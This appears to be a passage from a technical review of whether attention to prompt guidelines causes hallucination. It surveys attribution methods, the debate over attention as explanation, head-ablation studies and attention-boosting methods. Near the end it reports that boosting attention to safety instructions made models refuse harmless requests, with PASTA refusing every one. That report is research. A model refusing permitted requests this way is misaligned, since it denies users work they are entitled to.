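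### Why prediction does not identify a cause

A detector can work well just by tracking how difficult problems are. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a model whose attention to the guidelines depends on how hard a problem is, not on whether the model gets that problem right.

| | Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Guidelines' attention share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 90 | 10 | 30% |
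| Hard problems | 40 | 60 | 35% |

A detector that uses only the guidelines' share has an AUROC of 0.77 on all 200 solutions, which is similar to many published results and near the top of the range for the networks trained on *CLAWS* data. But its AUROC is exactly 0.5 when measured on only the easy problems or only the hard ones. Lowering the share to 30% on hard problems would make the detector useless without preventing any errors.

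Most detector studies can't rule this out. Binkowski et al. and van Dijk collected one answer per question, so their correct and incorrect answers always come from different questions.

The topic of a question can mislead a detector in the same way. A model is more likely to be wrong about an obscure person than a famous one, and an unusual name often takes more tokens to write. The extra tokens change how attention spreads over the question, whether or not that change contributes to the error.

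Answer length also predicted errors in van Dijk's check on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.64, because longer answers were more often wrong. The attention detector did much better on the same model and dataset, with an AUROC of 0.835, but a classifier trained on attention can learn part of the length effect, since the divergence from uniform attention depends on the number of tokens available.

An error can also change the attention that follows it. But van Dijk still got an AUROC of 0.767 using only attention within the prompt, compared with 0.871 using attention during the answer. So part of the signal exists before the model writes anything, and the error can't have caused that part. The difficulty of the question might still explain it, because the question is in the prompt.

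A detector can reduce hallucinations without identifying their cause. Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B write eight candidate continuations at a time and kept the one that Lookback Lens rated most factual. The proportion of news summaries without hallucinations rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. It reached 59.0% when they instead used an entailment model, which checks whether the article supports the text and uses none of Llama's attention weights. Any good predictor of errors can help choose between candidates, and neither method changes how Llama distributes its attention while writing them.

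## Why attention weights may not show what caused an output

A section of the prompt that gets more attention doesn't always have more influence on the output, although the over-focusing hypothesis assumes it does. An attention weight is only one of the quantities that determine what a token contributes, and researchers have argued since 2019 about how much this matters. The early experiments used small text classifiers, and later work on large language models has had more mixed results.

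### The size and direction of value vectors

An attention weight sets the fraction of a value vector that a head reads. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead:

contribution of token j = ‖aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖ = aᵢⱼ ‖f(xⱼ)‖

Here f(xⱼ) is the token's value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix, and the bars mean the vector's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

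Suppose a head gives a guideline token a weight of 0.6 and a problem token a weight of 0.4, and their transformed vectors have lengths of 0.5 and 2. The guideline token contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and the problem token contributes 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the token with more weight contributes less than half as much.

Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT, using 992 Wikipedia passages. BERT's heads put large weights on the marker that separates two paragraphs, but the marker contributed little because its vector tended to be shortest where its weight was largest (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. The correction therefore matters most for special markers and punctuation, which also tend to act as attention sinks.

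In the earlier worked example, the guidelines had an attention share of 31.5%, mostly because of the first token. If that token's value vector is a twentieth as long as each of the others, weighting attention by vector length cuts the guidelines' share to 7.2%. But researchers need to measure the lengths rather than assume that every sink has a short value vector, since SinkProbe relied mainly on sinks with large ones.

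A longer contribution doesn't necessarily affect the output more, either. In the two-token example, suppose the model's choice between two answers depends only on the first entry of the vector. The guideline token then supplies everything that affects the choice, even though its contribution is shorter. Contributions can also point in opposite directions and cancel out. Kobayashi and colleagues sum a token's contributions across all the heads in a layer before measuring the length, which accounts for cancellation between heads but not between tokens.

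### Information that has moved between tokens

In a model's first layer, the vector at each position represents the token there. Each attention step then adds information from other positions, so in a later layer, attention to one token may pass on content from another.

The *CLAWS* prompt starts with the guidelines, and tokens can't attend to later ones, so the guideline positions can't contain information about the problem. But the problem's positions can contain information from the guidelines, and the final instruction's positions can contain information from the whole prompt. If the guidelines came after the problem, their positions could contain information about it, and a model that seemed to over-attend to the guidelines might partly be using information from the problem.

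These indirect routes can be substantial. Suppose the problem's positions take 30% of their content from the guidelines in one layer. In the next layer, the current position gives 10% of its attention to the guidelines and 50% to the problem. The guidelines then supply 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.25 of the content that position receives, two and a half times their direct share. Kim and colleagues measured attention in the last layer, where the vectors have been mixed the most.

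Some methods try to trace information back through the layers. *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* (2024), a study of how language models translate ambiguous pronouns, uses one called ALTI-Logit, which traces the next token's score back to the input tokens and accounts for how the layers mix information between tokens. The study then adds up the contributions from one part of the input and divides by the total. The result is like an attention-mass percentage, but it uses contributions to the output instead of attention weights. The same calculation would work for a guideline section. Because explanation methods often disagree, the study also measures what happens when parts of the input are missing.

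### Parts of the model outside attention

Attention is also only one part of each layer. A residual connection carries the position's existing vector forward, and the layer adds the attention output to it. A feed-forward network then processes the result and adds its own output. Leaving out the steps that rescale the vectors:

h′ = h + attention(h)

h″ = h′ + feedforward(h′)

If one entry of the existing vector is 10 and attention adds 0.5, halving the attention output changes the sum from 10.5 to 10.25. The effect of that change depends on the feed-forward network and the later layers, which can amplify a small difference or dampen a large one. The feed-forward network can also add information that the model learned in training and that is not in the prompt. Two solutions could therefore have identical attention to every section and still differ because the model recalled a theorem correctly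 in one and incorrectly in the other.

Weighting by vector length doesn't solve this problem, because it covers only the attention step. Kobayashi and colleagues left the rest of the Transformer to future work.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, three papers tested whether attention weights explain what a model does. They mostly used recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time and were common in language research before Transformers. After the network processed the text, one or two attention layers combined its vectors and passed the result to a classifier.

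Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance. They compared the weights with gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a word's input changes slightly, and with the effect of deleting each word. On film reviews, the rank correlation was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with deletion, where 1 means an identical ranking. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simpler one that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. They suspected that the correlation was lower for the recurrent network because its vector for one word can contain information from all the others.

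Jain and Wallace also argued that different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested this by changing the weights and leaving the rest of the model alone. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to the word "waste". They found a very different set of weights that emphasised "was", and the model's score for the review stayed at 0.01. They found similar alternatives for many texts. The main exception was a set of hospital records in which a few words were enough to identify patients with diabetes, and changing the weights did change the prediction.

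In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) took classifiers that predicted the topic of a question or the rating in a review, set individual attention weights to zero, and rescaled the others to sum to one. Zeroing the highest weight usually affected the output more than zeroing a random one. But in the main recurrent models, for 84% to 90% of the texts, neither change altered the predicted class. Redundancy explains some of this, since a question about sport may contain several sentences that are each enough to identify the topic.

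Serrano and Smith removed items one at a time, in order of either attention weight or gradient, until the predicted class changed. In every model that mixed information between words, the texts where gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without mixing, the predicted class changed after far fewer removals, and attention order did about as well as gradient order or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

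*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. So Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to match the original predictions while attending as differently as possible. These models classified texts about as accurately as the originals, but the same change in attention reduced prediction accuracy more than Jain and Wallace's method had suggested.

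Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the weights were useful outside the model that produced them, by giving them to a simple classifier that processes each word separately. On film reviews, the classifier's F1 score was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. On two news datasets, however, the original recurrent model did almost as well with equal weights as with learned ones, so they excluded those datasets as poor tests of attention.

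Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, from a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its prediction. They defend attention as "an explanation; not the explanation" and accept that very different weights can produce the same prediction in some tasks. Attention weights can support the over-focusing hypothesis only if they explain the output faithfully, because the hypothesis is that attention to the guidelines caused the error.

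Later papers did not settle the matter. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argued that researchers who want to know which input tokens mattered should use methods designed for that purpose, such as gradients. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) described a study in which attention weights were essential to explaining models that process pairs of texts. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) judged the debate unlikely to end soon.

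None of the 2019 experiments tested a Transformer that generates text, and it is unclear whether attention weights would be more or less reliable in one. The weights were unreliable even in those classifiers, where attention had a short path to the output. A large language model has many more layers in which information can mix, which could make its weights less reliable. But a two-class prediction is a single number, which many different sets of weights can reproduce. Fewer sets may reproduce the output of a model that chooses among 200,000 possible tokens at every step. Serrano and Smith also warned that their test would be too coarse for language models, because almost any change might alter the output.

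### Deletion as a measure of influence

Researchers now often measure influence by deleting part of the input and checking whether the language model becomes less likely to produce the same output. ContextCite, a method from 2024, deletes random subsets of the sources the language model was given and records the probability of the original response each time. It then fits a linear model that predicts this probability from which sources remain, and uses each source's coefficient as its influence score.

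Deleting random subsets of a prompt can reveal influence that deleting one part at a time misses. Suppose a prompt has two worked solutions, A and B, that both contain the answer. The log-probability of the model's response is −1 if the prompt includes at least one of them and −5 if it includes neither. Deleting either one alone doesn't change the log-probability, so both would seem irrelevant if we only tested single deletions. Across all four combinations, the log-probability averages −1 with A and −3 without it. A's score is the difference, 2, and B's score is the same.

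The drawback is cost, because each new response needs its own set of deletions. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, trained a method called AT2 to predict the effects of deletion from attention:

score of source s = Σₕ θₕ Aₕ(s)

Here Aₕ(s) is head h's attention mass on source s, averaged over the response, and θₕ is a coefficient for how much to rely on that head. AT2 learns the coefficients by deleting random sources in a set of training examples. It can then score the sources of a new response without deleting any.

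AT2 performed about as well as methods that make many deletions for every response. A plain average over heads and layers was sometimes quite inaccurate, and earlier work had found that its accuracy depended heavily on the model. The average gives every head equal weight, even though heads can attend to different text. For example, when Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, a head in layer 19 attended to the three distances in the article, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended mostly to seemingly unrelated text.

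Attention weights in large language models contain information about what influenced an output, but researchers need deletion experiments to learn which heads to trust. Kim and colleagues averaged all the heads in the last layer with equal weight, and nobody has checked that average against deletion experiments for the five mathematics models.

### Attention as a source finder

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*, got good results from a plain average over heads, but only used a single layer near the middle of the model. Their method looks for the passage that supports each phrase in an answer. For every token in the phrase, it keeps the two prompt tokens with the most attention and discards isolated ones, which are often sinks. An improved version uses grammar to add related words, so for the phrase "one million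 dollars" it also includes "the company earned" and "in 2012".

The table gives results for Qwen2 7B on two datasets. Accuracy measures how often a method chose the passage that human annotators had marked. The drop measures how far the log-probability of the phrase fell when Ding and colleagues deleted the chosen passage, so a larger drop means the passage had more influence on the model.

| Method | Accuracy, QuoteSum | Accuracy, VERI-GRAN | Drop, QuoteSum | Drop, VERI-GRAN |
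|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passage | – | – | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Similarity of internal vectors | 80.4% | 67.1% | 5.85 | 3.47 |
| Gradients | 71.3% | 64.5% | 5.70 | 3.47 |
| Attention | 79.4% | 70.9% | 4.08 | 2.39 |
| Attention with grammar | 93.3% | 84.6% | 6.17 | 3.48 |
| Most influential passage | – | – | 6.41 | 4.03 |

Attention with grammar had the best accuracy on both datasets. On QuoteSum, it also came close to finding the most influential passage. Attention alone was more accurate than gradients, but the passages it chose had less influence on the model. A method's explanations can therefore be plausible, meaning they agree well with human judgment, but less faithful, meaning they are a weaker guide to what affected the output.

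Attention alone did far better than chance, so these results are a reason not to dismiss it altogether. But the task suits attention unusually well, because the answers mostly repeat wording from the documents and the method only has to find where that wording came from. Guidelines about novelty would affect a solution to a mathematics problem less directly, if at all, because the solution doesn't copy their phrases. Success at finding copied text is weak evidence that attention can measure this less direct influence.

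### Comparisons on hallucinated outputs

*Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares attention with gradients in vision-language models, including Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5. The paper defines the saliency of an attention weight as the absolute value of the weight multiplied by its gradient. The gradient measures how much the model's loss for the next token would change if that weight changed slightly. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.01 has a saliency of 0.005, while a smaller weight of 0.05 with a gradient of 2 has a saliency of 0.1, which is 20 times as high.

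In one example, Qwen2-VL described a room and correctly mentioned wallpaper, but wrongly called it blue. The attention maps for "wallpaper" and "blue" looked much alike, but saliency showed that "wallpaper" depended strongly on the words just before it, while "blue" depended on them very little. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the model hallucinates when its next word depends too little on its own recent output.

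Their result for the prompt is more directly relevant to over-focusing. The saliency of the user's prompt differed noticeably between correct and hallucinated words. But across 500 samples, it did not significantly affect whether the model was right, and they concluded that it was not the main cause of hallucination. This is evidence against the over-focusing hypothesis for image descriptions, though their prompts were short requests without long guidelines. Gradients are also a limited measure of influence, because they describe the effect of tiny changes to the attention weights and may not predict the effect of removing a whole section of the prompt.

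*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares attention, gradients and direct tests of influence in one hallucination detector. The detector splits a question into two-word phrases and neutralises each in turn by replacing its input vectors with an average vector. It records how each change affects the model's preference between its own answer and an alternative, then deletes the most influential phrase and repeats the test. The exact version tests every phrase, while two versions that need less computation use attention or gradients to choose which phrases to test.

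The table gives AUROC. The first column is for questions about scientists for which the model had the relevant knowledge. The second is for answers about athletes, musicians and buildings, scored by a detector trained only on questions about scientists.

| Model | Phrases chosen by | Scientists | New subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Testing all | 0.910 | 0.931 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attention | 0.906 | 0.922 |
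| Llama 3.1 8B | Gradients | 0.905 | 0.928 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Testing all | 0.861 | 0.848 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Attention | 0.835 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Gradients | 0.830 | 0.811 |

Choosing phrases by attention worked almost as well as testing every phrase for Llama, but for Qwen it lowered the detector's score on new subjects by nearly nine points, more than twice the drop from using gradients. Even the good results came from an easy test of attention. The attention version divides the text into 12 blocks and tests phrases from the six with the highest scores, so an influential phrase only has to be in one of those six. The detector also uses the model's internal vectors, which may make up for a poor choice of phrases.

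Tong and colleagues also found that strong influence does not by itself indicate an error. In the questions about scientists, keywords such as an award or a university influenced Llama's correct answers about as much as its incorrect ones. Neutralising a keyword shifted the balance between the two answers by 0.453 on average when Llama was wrong and 0.500 when it was right. Neutralising other text with the same number of tokens shifted it by less than 0.04 in both cases.

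In questions the model answered incorrectly, 19.3% of keyword pairs contained words that strongly supported different answers, compared with 13.7% in questions it answered correctly. Tong and colleagues then took 91 incorrectly answered questions with such a conflict and had the model answer each one ten more times. It was right 37.9% of the time with the original question, 52.4% after they neutralised the keyword supporting the wrong answer, 15.4% after they neutralised the one supporting the right answer, and 25.9% after they neutralised both.

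This is some of the best evidence that part of a prompt can lead a model towards an error. But it involves a few misleading words in a question, and the researchers chose questions where two keywords already conflicted. It also shows why measuring how much attention the guidelines get, or how much influence they have, would not be enough to explain the errors if they influence correct solutions just as strongly.

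### Checks for a claim about one section

A researcher who finds more attention to the guidelines in incorrect solutions can use six checks to find out what the difference means.

| Check | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Exclude the first token | The extra attention goes to a sink |
| Weight attention by the length of the value vectors | The attention transfers little content |
| Swap the order of the sections | The extra attention depends on position |
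| Insert a neutral section of the same length | Any long section would get extra attention |
| Compare solutions to the same prompt | Harder prompts produce both the attention and the errors |
| Delete the section | The section gets attention but has no influence |

The first two checks and the comparison within prompts could use Kim and colleagues' existing solutions. Swapping the sections or inserting a neutral one requires new solutions, because changing the prompt changes what the model writes. Deletion works with either.

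Swapping the sections puts the guidelines after the problem, so their positions can hold information about it, and the model may attend to them for that reason. It would therefore help to also test the original order with a neutral section in front, such as 200 tokens about the history of a town. The guidelines then no longer open the prompt, but their positions still can't hold information about the problem. If incorrect solutions also show extra attention to the neutral section, the effect probably has little to do with what the guidelines say.

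Researchers can test the guidelines' influence by deleting them from the prompt. One way is to keep an existing solution and measure how much less likely it becomes without the guidelines. If over-focusing on the guidelines causes errors, the drop per token should be larger for incorrect solutions than for correct ones. Another way, which tests the causal claim more directly, is to have the model write new solutions without the guidelines and count the errors.

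Deleting the guidelines also shortens the prompt and removes the definition of a new solution, so the model may attempt easier methods. Replacing them with neutral text of the same length, plus a one-line definition of a new solution, keeps the prompt's length and the task roughly the same. If the model makes as many errors as it did with the original prompt, both with this replacement and with the guidelines deleted, over-focusing on the guidelines is unlikely to have caused many of them.

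## Experiments that change the prompt, the attention or the heads

Researchers have tested what causes hallucination by changing the text of the prompt, switching off attention heads, and adjusting how much attention a section of the prompt receives or how much content it supplies. Several of these experiments show that text in a prompt can cause errors. It is much harder to show that attention to that text is responsible, because most interventions change several things at once.

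### Questions that assume something false

Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (*When Prompts Override Vision*, 2026) built a benchmark called HalluScope to separate three causes of error in vision-language models: poor perception, learned associations between objects, and information in the question. For each image, they chose an object that was present, an unrelated object that was absent, and an absent object that often appears in similar scenes. For a picture of a baseball game, these were a bat, a statue and a baseball cap.

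A model first answers yes-or-no questions about whether each object is in the image. It then gets a question that assumes the plausible but absent object is there, such as "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" Another language model judges whether the answer rejects the false assumption. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

| Model | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Plausible absent object | False assumption rejected |
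|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.85 | 89.17 | 58.50 | 5.85 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.32 | 96.57 | 85.33 | 57.96 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.08 | 95.20 | 80.69 | 64.39 |

LLaVA correctly answered that the plausible object was absent in 58.50% of cases, but rejected the question that assumed it was present in only 5.85%. So for at least half of the images, it answered correctly when asked directly but failed to reject the false assumption. Newer models do this less often. Qwen3-VL, for example, rejected the assumption 81.6% of the time.

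Some of the drop could come from the format of the question, though, rather than from its assumption. A model can answer a yes-or-no question with "no", but when asked to describe a logo, it has to correct the assumption without being given that option. A comparison with "What logo, if any, is on a baseball cap in this image?" would help separate the two effects, because that question keeps the task similar and removes most of the assumption.

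Khayatan and colleagues then trained the models to prefer answers that matched the image. LLaVA's rejection rate rose to 84.65%, which suggests that it could already detect the problem before this training. But its accuracy on objects that were present fell from 94.85% to 84.30%, so part of the increase came from the model answering more often that objects were absent.

These results support a version of the hypothesis in which models rely too much on what the prompt asserts. They don't show that attention is involved, because the experiments compare the models' answers, not their attention weights.

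### Adding text to the context

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadows in the Attention*, tested what happens as a prompt fills up with unhelpful text. They asked six models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters each, questions from TruthfulQA. After a baseline round, they added a snippet of text to the prompt in each of 15 further rounds. In one version, the snippets were relevant and mostly accurate, with a few subtle errors. The paper describes the snippets in the other version both as deliberately misleading and as true but unrelated to the question. This matters because a model can repeat a falsehood it reads in misleading text, whereas true but unrelated text can only distract it.

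With this second kind of snippet, the share of answers labelled as hallucinated reached 100% in all six models by round 5. With relevant snippets, it rose from 78% in round 1 to about 90% in round 15 for Llama 3.2 1B. However, the labelling rule is very strict, because it labels an answer as hallucinated if any one of three automatic checks finds a problem. One check flags names and numbers that are missing from the reference answers, so an answer that repeated a true fact from a snippet could fail it.

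Some of the scores are also suspicious. In the later rounds, different models' answers had the same average similarity to the reference answers, to four decimal places (0.8228 with relevant snippets). Models writing their own answers shouldn't match this closely. This could have happened if the scored text included the prompt, because the shared snippets would then have outweighed the differences between the answers.

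Wei and colleagues also measured how far each model's attention had moved from the baseline, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. It levelled off at about 0.69 in every model. They interpreted this as the point where attention "locks" and hallucinations become hard to correct. But with natural logarithms, the divergence can't exceed ln 2 (about 0.693), so it may have reached its ceiling. To compare prompts of different lengths, they padded the shorter attention distribution with values close to zero. Longer prompts can therefore increase the divergence whether or not the answer is wrong.

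Even with reliable labels, this design could only show that the added text caused errors. The researchers changed the text and observed the attention, so the attention could be a cause of the errors, a consequence of them or neither.

It can even be hard to tell which property of the added text matters. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models had to keep a running count over many steps while the researchers inserted other text. When the researchers inserted a wrong count, the model carried it forward in every run, and a reminder repeated at every step corrected it within one or two steps. Other inserted blocks also disrupted the count, and a shorter block did so much earlier than a longer one (at a median of step 18 against step 114 in one model). A draft of the paper attributed this difference to the blocks' content, but the researchers withdrew that explanation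 after a further test found no evidence that the text's relevance accounted for it.

### Removing heads that spread a false number

Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, changed both the prompt and the model. They used CountBench, a set of images with known object counts, and three models with about 7 billion parameters each (LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro). They first asked each model to count the objects in each image and kept the images it counted correctly. Then they asked it to describe one to five more objects than there were, for example "Describe the 4 waterlilies in the image" for a picture of three. If the model described four, they called this a prompt-induced hallucination. An inability to count is an unlikely explanation, because the model had already counted correctly.

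When an image contained two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number, although they followed the prompt in roughly 20% to 40% of cases. With more than four objects, they followed it in up to 80% to 90% of cases, almost regardless of how wrong it was. In one example, a model described 59 cats in a picture of nine. The models had been less confident in their original counts for images with more objects, so they may rely on the prompt when they are unsure of the count.

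To find the heads responsible, Rudman and colleagues ablated one head at a time by replacing its output at every token with its average output over the whole input. This keeps the head's typical output but removes anything specific to one token, such as the number in the prompt. They ranked the heads by how often ablation switched an answer from the false count to the true one. Ablating the top-ranked head did this in 49.0% of cases for LLaVA-OneVision, 38.9% for Qwen2-VL and 31.2% for Janus-Pro.

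They then ablated the top heads together and tested the same heads on colour. In the colour test, the prompt gave the wrong colour for an object in the image, such as purple for a yellow banana. The table gives percentages of answers before and after ablation.

| | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads ablated | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| False prompt: gives the false count | 42.58 → 1.42 | 56.51 → 3.22 | 64.10 → 10.19 |
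| False prompt: gives the true count | 45.68 → 77.80 | 37.70 → 70.66 | 30.54 → 70.90 |
| Neutral question: counts correctly | 76.89 → 81.24 | 78.49 → 79.29 | 80.32 → 79.41 |
| False prompt: gives the false colour | 99.04 → 4.79 | 79.73 → 20.28 | 85.22 → 44.58 |
| False prompt: gives the true colour | 0.96 → 79.24 | 20.27 → 70.10 | 14.78 → 45.08 |

Ablation nearly eliminated the false counts, and the model usually gave the true count instead. Ordinary counting barely changed, so the model didn't need these heads to read the image. The remaining answers to the false prompts often neither repeated nor corrected the false detail. For example, 16% of LLaVA-OneVision's descriptions in the colour test mentioned no colour after ablation.

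The colour results are especially useful because the researchers chose the heads using only the counting task. They don't describe a separate set of counting images for choosing the heads, so the counting results may be somewhat inflated. The number of heads ablated also matters. In Qwen2-VL, ablating the top three corrected 67.14% of false counts, but ablating the top ten corrected only 3.43%, apparently because it interfered with text generation.

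The paper doesn't report a comparison with randomly chosen groups of heads. The ranking partly makes up for this, because the tenth-best head in Qwen2-VL corrected only 5.5% of cases on its own, and nearly all the other heads must matter less individually. It would still be worth testing random groups, since ablating several heads together could have a larger effect.

LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL process images differently but are both built on the language model Qwen2. They have the same top two heads and share five of their top ten. The tendency to follow the prompt therefore probably comes from the language model, and text-only models may share it.

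This is strong evidence that relying too much on a prompt's content can cause hallucination. But searching for heads that over-attend to the prompt would have been a poor way to find the ones responsible. The top head in LLaVA-OneVision attends mostly to nearby text, and the top head in Qwen2-VL divides its attention between nearby text and the image. The top head in Janus-Pro attends almost entirely to the image. On an attention map, it would look like a head that keeps the model focused on the image, yet ablating it alone corrected almost a third of the false counts. None of the three heads had a clear peak of attention at the number the model generated.

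An attention map shows where a head takes information from, but not how later layers use it. All three heads are in the first layer, so every later layer builds on their output. A head can therefore strongly affect copying without attending from the answer back to the false number.

Ablating a few heads also changed attention in the rest of the model. In the layer with the largest increase, the attention mass on the image rose by 0.121 in LLaVA-OneVision, 0.053 in Qwen2-VL and 0.037 in Janus-Pro. The ablation caused both this increase and the better answers, so it is unclear how much the extra attention to the image contributed to the improvement.

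The experiment also differs from the *CLAWS* task in that its prompt contained a specific falsehood the model could copy. The guidelines in *CLAWS* contain no wrong answer, so copying from them can't explain a wrong solution as directly.

### Disrupting heads that attend to the system prompt

Yu and colleagues' method, Fox, comes closer to testing the over-focusing hypothesis because it targets heads that attend to the system prompt. At each step, it gives every head the risk score described earlier, which is high when a head attends strongly to the system prompt and spreads its attention thinly over the image. Fox measures attention from the last prompt token and the most recently generated token.

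Yu and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.818 from these scores, but that result depended on head weights fitted to the same outputs. System-prompt attention alone did about as well, so there is little evidence that the image term improved detection.

The weights can also be negative. If a head attended more to the system prompt in faithful outputs, its attention counted against hallucination, so a high AUROC doesn't mean that most heads attended more to the system prompt when the model hallucinated. Fox itself doesn't use these weights. It chooses heads by their raw scores during generation, so the overlap between fitting and testing doesn't inflate its results.

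In LLaVA-1.5, Fox disrupts the highest-scoring 45% of heads in each of its early and middle layers. For each of these heads, it subtracts a large constant γ from every attention score before the softmax. In exact arithmetic, this has no effect, because the constant cancels out:

exp(sⱼ − γ) / Σₘ exp(sₘ − γ) = exp(sⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sₘ)

Here sⱼ is the head's score for token j. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on rounding errors instead. Suppose γ is 10,000 and the model uses 16-bit floating-point numbers, which are 8 apart at that size. Three tokens with scores of 3, 0 and −2 would normally get weights of 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%. After the subtraction, all three scores round to −10,000, so each token gets a third of the weight.

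Rounding can also exaggerate small differences between scores. Two tokens with scores of 3.9 and 4.1 would normally get 45% and 55% of the attention. After the subtraction, the first score rounds to −10,000 and the second to −9,992, so the second token gets 99.97%. The outcome depends on where the scores fall between rounding steps, not on whether a token belongs to the system prompt, the image or the question. The intervention therefore can't isolate the effect of attention to the system prompt.

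Another complication is that Fox runs the model once normally and once with the heads disrupted, then combines the two sets of output scores. When the two runs roughly agree, it adds twice the disrupted scores to the normal ones. If they agree perfectly, this triples every score, which is equivalent to lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 1/3. The model then picks its most probable token more often, and this alone can reduce errors.

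The results suggest that it does. On POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether objects are in an image, LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy was 81.5% with ordinary sampling and 86.0% with Fox. Greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable token, gave 84.8% without any intervention, so it provides about three quarters of the improvement. In another test, Fox ignored the disrupted run whenever the two runs agreed, and accuracy fell to 81.75%, close to the result with ordinary sampling.

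In the fairest comparison, which used greedy decoding both with and without Fox, Fox raised average accuracy on POPE from 84.8% to 86.3%. When the model described images, the proportion of mentioned objects that weren't in the image fell from 15.4% to 12.2%. In a separate comparison, Fox did better on POPE than a version that disrupted randomly chosen heads. The heads Fox disrupts therefore seem to contribute to hallucination, but their attention to the system prompt may not be the reason. A more specific test would subtract a constant from the attention scores of only the system-prompt tokens, then do the same for an equally long stretch of the question.

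### Increasing attention to instructions

If too much attention to instructions causes errors, increasing that attention should cause more errors. Several methods increase it, usually to make models follow instructions better. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) introduces one called Spotlight. The user marks the instructions in a prompt, and Spotlight measures the attention mass m that each head gives them. If m is below a target t, Spotlight adds log(t/m) to the attention scores of the marked tokens, which multiplies their weights before normalization by t/m.

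If the mass is 0.02 and the target is the paper's default of 0.10, the multiplier is 5. The new mass is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.98), or about 0.093. Every other token loses about 7% of its weight, including tokens the model needs from the problem or document.

As a result, all seven models followed instructions better on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. The proportion of prompts for which Llama 3.1 8B obeyed every instruction rose from 42% to 51%.

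Accuracy also rose on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs among eight distractors. Llama 3.1 8B's exact-match score went from 54% to 59%. For this benchmark, Venkateswaran and Contractor appear to have marked the supporting facts instead of the instructions. The result shows that extra attention to relevant evidence can help, which is compatible with the hypothesis that more attention to instructions causes more errors.

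Setting Spotlight's target very high made the output incoherent. In a safety test with instructions to refuse harmful requests, raising the target also made the model refuse more harmless ones. An earlier method called PASTA, which applies a fixed adjustment to selected heads, made two models refuse every harmless request. These refusals are errors of over-focusing in the ordinary sense, because the models applied an instruction where it didn't belong. But they aren't hallucinations, and Venkateswaran and Contractor didn't measure a hallucination rate. They list the effect of emphasising unimportant parts of a prompt as future work, which would test the hypothesis much more directly.

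In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason to expect such errors. Their method, InstABoost, adds the same constant B to the attention scores of all instruction tokens in every head and layer. They analysed an idealised model in which instructions and the rest of the prompt compete as sets of logical rules. In this model, a larger B makes it harder for the rest of the prompt to override the instructions, but if B is too large, the details needed for the task get too little weight to have any effect. They call this instruction over-focus.

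This did little harm to a small model trained to apply logical rules. Raising B from 0 to 2.5, which multiplies the instructions' exponentiated attention scores by about 12, lowered accuracy on ordinary problems only from 99.6% to 99.3%. This shows that a model can tolerate a lot of extra attention to instructions, at least on a simple task with little irrelevant material.

Guardieiro and colleagues also compared InstABoost, Spotlight and PASTA on 15 tasks with Llama 3 8B, and found that Spotlight made answers less relevant. The tasks included truthfulness and general knowledge, so this comparison comes closer than the Spotlight paper to measuring whether attention to instructions affects factual errors. But success on each task means producing the behaviour that its instruction asks for. Extra attention to an instruction to be truthful could reduce errors because the model obeys it, even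 if extra attention to irrelevant guidelines would increase them. There appears to be no published experiment that boosts attention to an instruction unrelated to the facts and then counts factual errors.

Increasing attention to the prompt doesn't automatically test the hypothesis either. The method in *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) increases attention to the user's whole message, taking weight from the response so far, the chat-template markers, and the tokens that mark the start and end of the text. In a task like *CLAWS*, the guidelines and the problem are both in the user's message, so both would gain weight. Some of that weight would also come from a likely attention sink.

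### Changing what one section contributes

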